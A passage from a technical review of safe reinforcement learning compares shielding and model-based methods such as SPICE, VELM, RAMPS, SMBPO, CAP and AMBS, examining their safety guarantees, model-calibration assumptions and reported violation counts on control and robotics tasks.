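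Anderson and colleagues present this as convergence to the optimal safe policy, but more training alone shrinks only the $1/T$ term. If the shield keeps changing a third of the actions, the term with $\zeta$ does not shrink. The policy is guaranteed to approach the optimum only if the shield almost never intervenes and the model becomes nearly exact.

### Violations on ten tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with the original implementation of CPO, which is model-free, and with CSC-MBPO, their own version of Conservative Safety Critics, whose original code was not available. CSC-MBPO has the same training loop, learned model and learning algorithm as SPICE, but it uses a pessimistic critic to filter actions by resampling. The comparison with CSC-MBPO therefore measures the effect of the filter, while the comparison with CPO also includes the benefit of training in a learned model.

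The comparison between SPICE and CSC-MBPO still isn't quite even, because only SPICE is given the unsafe set in advance. CSC-MBPO also omits the original CSC method's constraint on policy updates.

The tasks include balancing a pendulum, driving a car out of a valley (mountain-car), following another car (acc, for adaptive cruise control) and steering robots along roads or around obstacles. The table shows violations during training, starting with the tasks on which the shield did best relative to the critic. The last column is CSC-MBPO's violations divided by SPICE's.

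| Task | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 | 398 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 | 62 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 | 2.2 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 | 1.6 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 | 1.2 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 | 0.95 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 | 0.90 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 | 0.48 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
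| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Anderson and colleagues summarise the results with a geometric mean of the violation ratios, which matches the table if one leaves out the two tasks without violations. By this measure, CPO had 9.48 times as many violations as SPICE, and CSC-MBPO had 3.77 times as many. CPO therefore had about 2.5 times as many violations as CSC-MBPO, and replacing the critic with the shield accounts for the remaining factor of 3.8.

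Most of that 3.8 comes from two tasks, mountain-car and obstacle. On the other six tasks with violations, the mean ratio of CSC-MBPO's violations to SPICE's is only 1.09. Across all tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations and CSC-MBPO had 8,181, a reduction of 44% instead of the published 73%. The shield was much better than the critic on mountain-car and obstacle, clearly better on the pendulum and road-2d, and about as good or worse on the rest.

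SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the reasons are the error of the linear approximation and a horizon too short to cover dangers that a critic can learn to predict. The second reason fits acc well because that task is similar to the example of the car and the wall.

SPICE had 2 violations in the obstacle task and 1,861 in obstacle2. Wang and Zhu explain in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* that the obstacle is off to the side in the first task, so the robot meets it only while exploring, whereas in the second it stands between the start and the goal. A short-sighted shield seems enough to stop random excursions, but not to protect an agent that has to pass close to the danger in every episode.

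In most tasks, SPICE's return was close to CPO's and about the same as CSC-MBPO's, though Anderson and colleagues published the returns only as curves. They trained each method from nine random starting points and stopped every run after 48 hours. A slow method that reached this limit would have had fewer environment interactions in which to fail, but the paper gives no running times for individual tasks.

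Safety also depended on the horizon. Looking only one step ahead generally gave poor safety because the agent easily reached states with no safe action left. Every increase in the horizon reduced violations on the obstacle task, but very long horizons increased them again on acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d. The error margins grew until no plan satisfied the inequalities, and the backup controller, which can't always keep the system safe, had to take over. A horizon of five worked well on most tasks, though tuning it for each one could have improved the results.

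### A better model for the shield

In *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes SPICE, Anderson (2023) acknowledges that the method is hard to apply to complex environments. The next chapter covers neural safety critics, which scale better but have weaker guarantees. Other researchers kept the shield and looked for a better model.

Wang and Zhu blame the linear approximation for many of SPICE's violations. Their method, VELM, searches for a formula for the motion, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines. It then imitates the neural policy with a simpler controller that is linear in the state, with different coefficients at each time step. A verification program calculates every state that this controller could reach under the learned formula during an episode, and VELM adjusts the controller until all of them are safe. The neural policy may act as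 long as the predicted next state stays inside this verified region, and otherwise the linear controller takes over.

On ten tasks, six of them from SPICE's experiments, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also intervened much less. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, VELM's shield changed 12% of the actions and SPICE's changed 81%. On the obstacle task, they changed 11% and 70%. SPICE earned substantially less reward than SAC without any safety measure, as one would expect from the $\zeta$ term in its theorem. On the pendulum, SPICE's intervention rate rounded to zero, but the original experiment had 1,211 violations, so the shield was probably missing real dangers.

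VELM also calculates its shield once per policy, whereas SPICE solves an optimisation problem at every step. Building the shields took between 10 and 808 seconds per task. But VELM's success depends on whether a short formula can describe the system, and the largest system tested had seven state variables.

A system with hundreds of variables needs a different kind of model. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a Koopman model, in which a neural network calculates extra features so that the state and features together evolve almost linearly. For example, gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, so a model that includes the sine as a feature can describe that pull with a linear formula. The same pair of matrices then applies in every state, so the shield no longer needs a new approximation at every step.

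The paper's filter, RAMPS, also limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary. At each step, it searches for the longest horizon, up to five, that still has a valid plan. The experiments included SPICE with a linear model and with the Koopman model, to separate the effect of the model from that of the filter. The table shows average violations during training. "Failed" means that training stopped or that the agent never completed a safe episode. The last row gives the best result among three methods that use costs but no shield.

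| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, linear model | 495 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS with PPO, linear model | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS with PPO, Koopman model | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| Best method without a shield | 91 | 620 | 122 | 1,221 | 172 |

On the pendulum, replacing the model removed more than 80% of SPICE's violations, so the model caused most of them, not the way the shield used it. The filter mattered more on the walking and running robots, where RAMPS did far better than SPICE even with a plain linear model. On the pendulum, SPICE with a linear model also did worse than all three methods without a shield. This is strong evidence against the idea that a shield from a learned model is safer than a neural method regardless of the model's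 quality.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested Conservative Safety Critics and three model-based methods, including VELM, on the larger robots, and all four had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 environment interactions. RAMPS needed at most 0.4 milliseconds per step on the tasks up to Ant, which is fast enough for most robots.

The same group's *Safer Policies* paper presents Sparkd, which combines SPICE's weakest preconditions with a Koopman model. When no plan satisfies every inequality, Sparkd may break those for later steps at a very high penalty, as long as the first action meets its own condition exactly. It therefore doesn't hand control to a backup policy merely because the error margins at step 5 are too large. But when Sparkd breaks the later inequalities, its theorem guarantees only that the next state is safe, which would not help the fast car. If every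 available action leads straight into the unsafe set, no plan can meet the first condition either.

On the hopper, Sparkd had 161 violations, while SPICE with a Koopman model had 459 in the RAMPS experiments. The methods without a shield had nearly identical counts in the Sparkd and RAMPS experiments. The relaxed inequalities may explain much of Sparkd's lower count, although the two methods may also differ in how they train the policy.

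Ambadkar and colleagues also ran SPICE on three of its original tasks, for 200,000 steps each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the violations.

| Task | SPICE | Sparkd |
|---|---|---|
| acc | 74 ± 147 | 14 ± 14 |
| car-racing | 0 ± 0 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| pendulum | 494 ± 127 | 87 ± 7 |

SPICE's standard deviation on acc is twice its mean, so a few bad runs can determine the result of a comparison on that task. SPICE had no violations on car-racing, compared with 1,169 in the original experiment. Ambadkar and colleagues ended each episode at the first violation and subtracted 100 from the reward, which may account for part of the difference. The two experiments' violation counts are not comparable, even though the tasks have the same names.

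## Keeping model error from causing violations

SPICE uses the same error bound in every state, but a learned model is usually accurate where the agent has been and much less accurate elsewhere. Other methods let the assumed error vary by state, or train the policy to avoid states where the model is unreliable.

### How a learned model goes wrong

To look 20 steps ahead, a program has to feed the model's predictions back into it 19 times. Suppose a model of the braking car overestimates the loss of speed by 0.01 m/s at every step of 0.1 seconds. The predicted position is wrong by 0.21 metres after 20 steps and by 0.82 metres after 40, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error. Errors can be even larger with neural networks because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a wrong prediction may be a state unlike any in the training data, which makes the network's next prediction even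 less reliable.

A model can also be badly wrong at the first step. If the car has never driven faster than 10 m/s, the data doesn't determine what the network predicts at 20 m/s.

Training a policy inside the model makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose the model is right about 99 bends in a road but wrongly predicts that the car can take the hundredth at full speed. A policy trained in this model to drive fast will learn to take that bend at full speed, because the model predicts a high reward and no crash. The same selection effect makes a filter pick actions whose danger a critic underestimates.

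A shorter horizon limits compounding but can miss irrecoverable states.

### From one-step error to total cost

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's real cost can be above the cost that a model predicts. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for safety costs. If $\hat J_C(\pi)$ is the predicted cost of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its real cost, one can write the result as

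$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat J_C(\pi) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,E_{\text{model}}\left[e(s,a)\right].$$

Here $e(s,a)$ is the difference that one wrong prediction makes to the expected future cost. The average is over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time and adds up the changes.

Suppose an episode ends at the first failure, so the future cost is a probability, and the model assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states. Then $e$ is at most 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the real failure probability can be up to

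$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01} = 0.099$$

above the predicted one. To keep the difference below 0.03, the model may misplace only about 0.03% of the probability. Bootstrapping amplifies a critic's errors by the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so in the worst case a model has no advantage here.

In a continuous system, the size of $e$ depends on where the error occurs. If the model predicts that the car will be 7.01 metres from the wall and it is really 7.00 metres away, the future cost is nearly always the same. But at the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states, one centimetre can determine whether the car crashes.

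### A penalty that outweighs any reward

Thomas and colleagues' Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) uses the model to train a policy to avoid irrecoverable states, without a filter. It changes the learning problem so that an agent that enters the unsafe set stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

The penalty $C$ has to be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a failure can make up for it. By assumption, an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps. An action that leads to such a state can therefore earn at most $r_{\max}$, the highest possible reward, for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. A safe action can always earn at least $r_{\min}$, the lowest possible reward, forever. With both discounted totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the safe action is better if

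$$\left(1-\gamma^{H^*}\right) r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C < r_{\min},$$

which means

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10, and 1.73 if $H^*$ is 100. The penalty applies at every step, so 0.11 per step adds up to 11, compared with a maximum return of 100. If damage takes 500 steps to appear, $C$ must exceed 151, so the method suits systems in which failure follows quickly.

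This result describes the best policy in the real environment, which the agent can't calculate without knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend it to a model $\hat T$ that predicts a set of possible next states. The model is calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. A pessimistic value then assumes the worst state in each set:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)}\,\max_{a'}\,\underline{Q}(s',a'),$$

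where $\tilde r$ is the reward including the penalty. With a calibrated model, $\underline{Q}$ is never above the true value. The theorem follows almost at once. If some action in a state has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe, because every unsafe action has a lower one.

The condition in this theorem can fail even when a safe action exists. Suppose a car's brakes deliver 5 m/s², but the data only show that they deliver between 4.8 and 5.2. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, but in the worst case the model allows, it needs 10.4. At 11 metres from the wall, braking meets the condition and the theorem applies. At 10.2 metres no action meets it, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the real car could still stop. Far from the data, the sets are so large that the condition will rarely hold.

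In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension from deterministic systems to random ones. They call an action irrecoverable if even the best later behaviour fails with probability at least $p$, and they assume that such actions lead to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of the inequalities for the penalty has a solution only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, but they also note that $q$ can't be greater than $p$, so no penalty satisfies it. If $p$ is 10%, an action that fails 10.1% of the time is irrecoverable but barely worse than one that fails 9.9% of the time, and no fixed penalty makes an agent prefer the second for every choice of rewards.

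### What SMBPO does in practice

In practice, SMBPO trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state. It simulates ten steps from states the agent has visited, picking one of the networks at random for each step. A critic and a policy learn from a mixture of 90% simulated and 10% real steps. The critic's targets average over the networks' predictions, although the theorem requires the worst one. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration.

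The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the tested algorithm. The policy also picks its actions partly at random, so it can take an unsafe action even if the critic ranks that action last.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah whose head must not touch the ground, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They compared it with four model-free methods: SQRL, the model-free version of Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, and reward constrained policy optimisation, which subtracts a safety critic's score from the reward. They report that SMBPO reached a similar or higher return with a fraction of the violations, but they published the violation counts only as curves, averaged over five runs.

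Training inside a model accounts for some of this advantage but apparently not all of it. MBPO, the same algorithm with $C = 0$, learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more violations. Larger values of $C$ reduced violations substantially but slowed the growth of reward.

The critics that SMBPO was compared with also had very short warning ranges. Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety discount and the threshold for Recovery RL and used the same values for the other model-free methods. By the earlier formula for how far ahead a discounted score can warn, these values give an error-free critic at most two steps of warning on the hopper and the half-cheetah, three on the ant and one on the humanoid. No combination they tried would have given more than four. SMBPO simulated ten steps, and its critic, with a discount of 0.99, could account for danger further ahead than that. The experiment is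 good evidence that SMBPO works, but it doesn't show that a critic with a longer warning range would have done worse than SMBPO.

### Making uncertain actions more expensive

Ma and colleagues put the simulation lemma to direct use. Their method, CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), adds an extra cost to actions whose outcome the model can't predict well. In the model, the policy has to satisfy

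$$E_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\right)\right] \le d,$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a weight. If $\kappa u$ is at least as large as the error term in the lemma everywhere, any policy that meets this limit in the model also meets it in the real environment.

For a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable choice is

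$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried the action in that state. The guarantee then holds with probability $1-\delta$, and a slightly larger $u$ extends it to every policy used during training.

This formula gives a bound far too loose to use. In a grid with 64 squares, four actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent would have to try each action in each square about 7,900 times to bring $u$ down to 0.1. After 15,000 steps spread evenly over the grid, $u$ is still about 1.2, although the quantity it bounds can't be greater than 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no permitted policy.

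In practice, $u$ is set to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa$ is adjusted after each episode by the same rule as a Lagrange penalty, so $\kappa$ rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit. But a larger $\kappa$ raises the estimated cost of uncertain actions only, whereas a larger Lagrange penalty puts more weight on every action's cost.

In 100 randomly generated grids of 64 squares, CAP never used a policy that exceeded the limit. The agent with $\kappa$ fixed at 0, which made no allowance for model error, used more policies that exceeded the limit than agents with any other setting, as one would expect if policies exploit a model's errors. Agents with small fixed values of $\kappa$ also exceeded the limit during training and ended up with less reward than CAP.

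Ma and colleagues then tested CAP with neural models on two larger tasks. A half-cheetah had to keep its speed down, and a racing car, shown in overhead camera images, had to avoid ever skidding. The table compares CAP with PPO-Lagrangian and with FOCOPS, the method from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. The last column counts the 1,000-step episodes that went over the cost limit.

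| Task | Method | Environment interactions | Return | Cost (limit) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 (152) | 1.7 |
| Half-cheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 (152) | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 (152) | 108 |
| Half-cheetah | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 (152) | 203 |
| Racing car | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 (0) | 93 |
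| Racing car | PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 (0) | 101 |
| Racing car | FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 (0) | 172 |
| Racing car | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 (0) | 581 |

After 100,000 interactions, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations on the half-cheetah only because it had not yet learned to run fast. It needed about ten times as many interactions to reach CAP's return, and it exceeded the limit in 11% of its episodes, compared with 1.7% for CAP. With the racing car, CAP exceeded the limit in nearly half of its episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had only slightly more violations than CAP, but its low return suggests that it avoided skidding by barely driving.

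For the half-cheetah, $u$ is the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts. This is a questionable measure of ignorance, because a network can predict very little noise in a state it has never seen. For the racing car, Ma and colleagues used the disagreement between several networks, which is closer to what the theory requires.

### Filtering against the worst plausible model

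CAP chooses plans that should be safe on average. A filter can instead use the uncertainty to check each action. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, start from a model that predicts a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each state variable. They consider every environment of the form

$$f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1,$$

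where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. An imaginary opponent chooses $\eta$, and with it the outcome of each action within the plausible range.

Before the filter is used, a backup policy is trained in simulation to minimize future cost while this opponent acts to maximize it. Training also produces a pessimistic estimate of the policy's future cost from each state. At each step, the filter considers the actions that keep this estimate below a threshold $\xi$ even after the opponent's worst choice, and picks the one closest to the proposed action. It searches only one step ahead because the estimate covers the cost after that. If the estimate for the current state is already above $\xi$, the backup policy takes over.

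If the data show only that the car's brakes deliver $5 \pm 1$ m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and the car has to start braking 12.5 metres from the wall. Once more braking data reduce the uncertainty to $\pm 0.2$ m/s², it can wait until 10.4 metres. A predictive filter with a fixed error set would keep the larger margin even with the new data.

Curi and colleagues prove that the filtered policy stays out of the unsafe set for $K$ steps with a probability that depends on $\xi$ and the noise. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the plausible range for all states and actions at once, that the pessimistic cost falls on average from every safe state under the backup policy, and that training finds the best possible backup policy. In practice, they treat $\xi$ as a setting to tune.

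The filter was tested on controlling the pitch of an aircraft and on a half-cheetah with a speed limit, for 100,000 interactions each. The first 10,000 were random actions without the filter, which happened to be safe from the given starting states. The filter had no violations on either task. The three methods compared with it, an unconstrained agent, a Lagrangian method and a model-based planner called Safe-CEM, all had violations on the aircraft task. On the half-cheetah, Safe-CEM had none either, but it earned less reward than the filter. The half-cheetah is the easier test of a backup policy, because the robot slows down if it does nothing.

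### Carrying the uncertainty forward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) checks a whole recovery instead of a single step. It models the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them.

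The shield checks whether the backup policy could still rescue the system if the agent took its proposed action once. It predicts the result of that action, followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. Each prediction starts from the full spread of possible states in the previous one, so the calculation includes compounding error. Around each prediction, the shield draws an ellipsoid that should contain nearly all of the possible states. The agent may take the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside a set where the backup policy can keep the system forever. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

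Checking the same thing with random simulations would be much slower. At every step, it would take about 46,000 simulations without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a recovery fails at most once in 10,000 attempts.

If each check may be wrong with probability 0.0001, the theorem guarantees safety with probability 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. This requires that the system starts inside the invariant set, the Gaussian processes are calibrated, and the spread of possible states is close to a normal distribution. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the chance that one predicted state lies outside its ellipsoid as the chance that any state in the recovery does. In a recovery of 20 steps, the true chance could be up to 20 times as high.

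The designer also has to supply the backup policy and its invariant set. On most tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the backup policy from a linear approximation of the true equations of motion. "Unknown dynamics" therefore means unknown to the agent, since the designer knows at least how the system moves near one resting point.

At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks. CPO's probability of staying safe ranged from 90% to 100% across tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's from 0% to 100%. On cart-pole, the shielded agent learned to balance the pole more than ten times as fast as either. Early in training, though, it committed violations because its Gaussian processes were not yet calibrated. Staying safe also reduced the return on some tasks. When the cart had to move at a certain speed while balancing the pole, the shielded agent's average return was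 31, while CPO's was 152 with a 2% chance of failure.

On the hopper, the backup policy's invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The robot stood still for the whole episode, which counts as perfect safety because it never fell.

In the technical appendix, Goodall and Belardinelli test whether the predicted states follow a normal distribution, using 5,000 samples per step. The states mostly do on cart-pole, but on the tasks with obstacles their distributions are clearly skewed from about the twelfth step on. The deviations are small, and Goodall and Belardinelli consider them negligible. But the guarantee concerns the outermost 0.01% of the distribution, where on average only 0.5 of the 5,000 samples would fall, so the test can't confirm that the distribution is normal there.

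### One policy for many sampled worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on a set of sampled models instead of searching for the worst one. It first draws complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process, then adjusts them before each episode to stay within the range that the data still allow. It then looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the average model while keeping cost at least a small margin below the limit in every sampled model.

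Such a policy might never visit the states that the agent needs to learn about. Vignola and colleagues therefore also require the total uncertainty along the predicted path to be above a minimum. If the best safe policy already passes through enough uncertain states, this requirement doesn't change the policy. When no safe policy can meet the requirement any more, there is little left to learn and exploration stops.

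They prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit, and that learning ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent can reach through a continuous path of safe policies. The guarantee limits only expected cost, the weaker kind of safety used in CMDPs, so single episodes may still exceed the limit. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, a known limit $B$ on how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every model permitted at the start.

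The proof needs a very large number of sampled worlds because one of them has to be almost identical to the real one. For example, a system might have four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an initial policy that stays 1 below the limit. One sampled world then has to match the real one to within 0.0000005 everywhere. With $B = 3$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 200 million samples, even without the term for this precision. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

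The agent was tested in simulation on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, both starting from hanging. It kept to the limit in every episode of all five runs per task and came close to the best possible return. A comparison agent that checked the limit only under the average model exceeded it on both tasks.

A neural version was also tested on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Recorded drives provided the initial model and policy. Over three runs, the car improved on that policy and stayed safe. A version that used only the average of its cost estimates had more costly collisions. The theorem doesn't cover the neural version.

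### Can anyone know that a model is calibrated?

All of these guarantees depend on calibration, which neural network training does not ensure. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's mean predictions as the set of possible next states. That set has only a few points, so in a continuous system it almost never contains the true next state. Using the whole range between the lowest and highest predictions is better, but it still misses the true state too often. If five networks make independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low, all five err in the same direction 6% of the time. With 17 independent state variables, the number a half-cheetah has, at least one true value falls outside its range in two thirds of predictions.

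Widening the range by a factor such as $\beta$ makes this less likely, but no factor helps if the networks all give the same wrong answer. That can easily happen where they have no data, or if they share a mistaken assumption, like the wrong mass in the experiment of Wagener and colleagues.

Gaussian processes have a proof of calibration, but it requires a limit $B$ that can't be determined from the data. It also assumes that the motion is about as smooth as the designer has specified, which is doubtful when a foot hits the ground. The margins are also wide. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, with $B = 3$, four state variables, 95% confidence and a moderate amount of data (an information gain of 20), the true value may lie up to 10 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.82 for Goodall and Belardinelli's ellipsoids.

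Vignola and colleagues reply that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, since nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the system. This is fair, and it applies equally to critics, since ProSh's guarantee requires a bound on the critic's largest error, which is just as hard to know.

The experiments also suggest that rough estimates of uncertainty are much better than none. Agents that ignored uncertainty had more violations in the grids of Ma and colleagues, on both simulated tasks of Vignola and colleagues, and on the real racing car. But none of these tests is large enough to show that the failure rate is low. A run of 100 episodes without a violation, like those of Curi and colleagues, is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

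A model has one clear advantage over a critic because every environment interaction tests it. If a model's ranges should contain the true next state 99% of the time, 10,000 steps should produce about 100 misses, and a designer who counts 500 knows that the ranges are too narrow. This check requires no failures, whereas a designer can discover that a critic trained on a yes-or-no signal underestimates danger only after failures occur. However, the count covers only visited states, and a filter depends most on the model's predictions for the states just beyond them.

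## Filters that use a learned model and a critic together

A learned model is usually accurate for the next few steps and less accurate further ahead. A critic can predict more distant danger, but its predictions are hard to check before something goes wrong. Several methods therefore use the model to predict the next few steps and the critic to score the last predicted state. Many of them also train the critic on failures simulated by the model.

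### What each part corrects

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and needs 10 metres to stop. A filter uses a model to predict five steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. If the car coasts, the model predicts that it will be 7 metres from the wall after those steps. A filter that used only the model would let it coast, because the predicted path doesn't reach the wall. A critic that scores the predicted state can mark it as unsafe, because a car at 7 metres and 10 m/s can't stop in time. The filter then brakes at 12 metres, while the car still has room to stop.

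The critic covers the later steps, so the model has to predict only a few steps ahead, which limits compounding error. But discounting over so few steps barely reduces the critic's errors.

Training the critic on rollouts from the learned model addresses the shortage of recorded failures. The model can learn from a few crashes and then generate thousands of imagined ones without any further environment interaction. Retraining the critic on the new policy's imagined behaviour whenever the policy changes keeps its scores up to date.

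The model can't reliably predict kinds of failure that are missing from its data, and a critic trained on its predictions learns the same errors. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, it predicts that a car 8 metres from the wall will stop in time, and the critic will score that state as safe. A critic trained on real crashes might score it as unsafe.

### Approximate model-based shielding

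*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents AMBS, a filter that combines a learned model and a critic for agents that see only images. AMBS builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model. The world model compresses the images seen so far into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how that state will change. AMBS also trains the world model to predict a cost of $C$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The designer has to label each real state as safe or unsafe, but doesn't have to supply equations of motion.

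Inside this world model, AMBS trains a task policy that maximises reward, a backup policy that minimises cost, and two critics that estimate the task policy's future cost. At each real step, the filter works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 random futures of 15 steps each, which start with the proposed action and continue with the task policy.
3. A program adds up the predicted costs in each future and the critics' score for its last state, and uses the total to decide whether the next 30 steps are safe.
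4. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

Goodall and Belardinelli require a 90% chance of staying safe and add a margin of 9 percentage points for estimation error, so at least 99% of the 512 futures must be free of violations. The backup policy therefore takes over if six or more contain one. If the true risk is 3%, about 15 futures will contain a violation, so the filter nearly always intervenes even though the designer permits a risk of 10%.

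An earlier filter for Atari games, bounded prescience shielding, searched through action sequences in the real game simulator and looked only five steps ahead. With 18 joystick actions, there can be 1.9 million such sequences. AMBS avoids this search by following only the task policy, so it checks whether the task policy is about to fail, but not whether the backup policy could still prevent the failure. It may intervene too early if the backup policy could still easily prevent the failure later, or too late if the backup policy is poor.

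### What the critics add to the look-ahead

A future counts as safe if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}c_t + \gamma^{H-1}\min\{v_1(s_H), v_2(s_H)\} < \gamma^{T-1}C,$$

where $H = 15$ is the model's horizon, $T = 30$ the full look-ahead, $c_t$ the predicted cost, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two critics' scores. The right side is the discounted cost of a violation at step 30. (The published formula omits the factor $\gamma^{H-1}$, which would extend the look-ahead to 44 steps.)

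This rule lets the critics extend the look-ahead only for failures that are almost certain. The first version of the method, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), used a discount of 0.999, so the threshold is $0.999^{29}C \approx 0.97C$. If the critics correctly predict a 90% chance of failure after step 15, the total is below $0.9C$ and the future counts as safe. The scores also need to be very precise, because those for guaranteed failures at steps 30 and 40 differ by only 1% of $C$.

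Using the lower of the two scores makes the check even less cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli chose it to keep the critics from overestimating costs and the filter from intervening too often. The bias measurements in CPO and PID Lagrangian showed that cost critics can also underestimate costs.

### How many imagined futures are enough?

Estimating the probability of staying safe is like estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. To keep the error within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

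$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. For an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this gives $50 \times \ln 200 \approx 265$. The number doesn't depend on how many pixels the image has or how complicated the game is. With the 512 futures that AMBS samples, the chance of a sampling error above 0.09 is only about 0.05%.

The formula assumes that the futures come from the true environment. If a model overestimates how well a car brakes, simulating more futures gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

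For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a second bound that requires four times as many sampled futures, or 1,060 in this example. This bound allows half the permitted error to come from sampling and half from the model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the bound to continuous states. Over 30 steps, its condition means that the model can misplace no more than about 0.17% of the probability at each step, in every state.

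Generating 1,060 futures takes little compute, but learning such an accurate model takes many real samples. For a small grid in which each move has four possible outcomes, the 2023 paper's formula requires about 12 million real tries of each action in each square. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Nobody can check whether a neural world model trained on images meets the condition.

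### Results on Atari games

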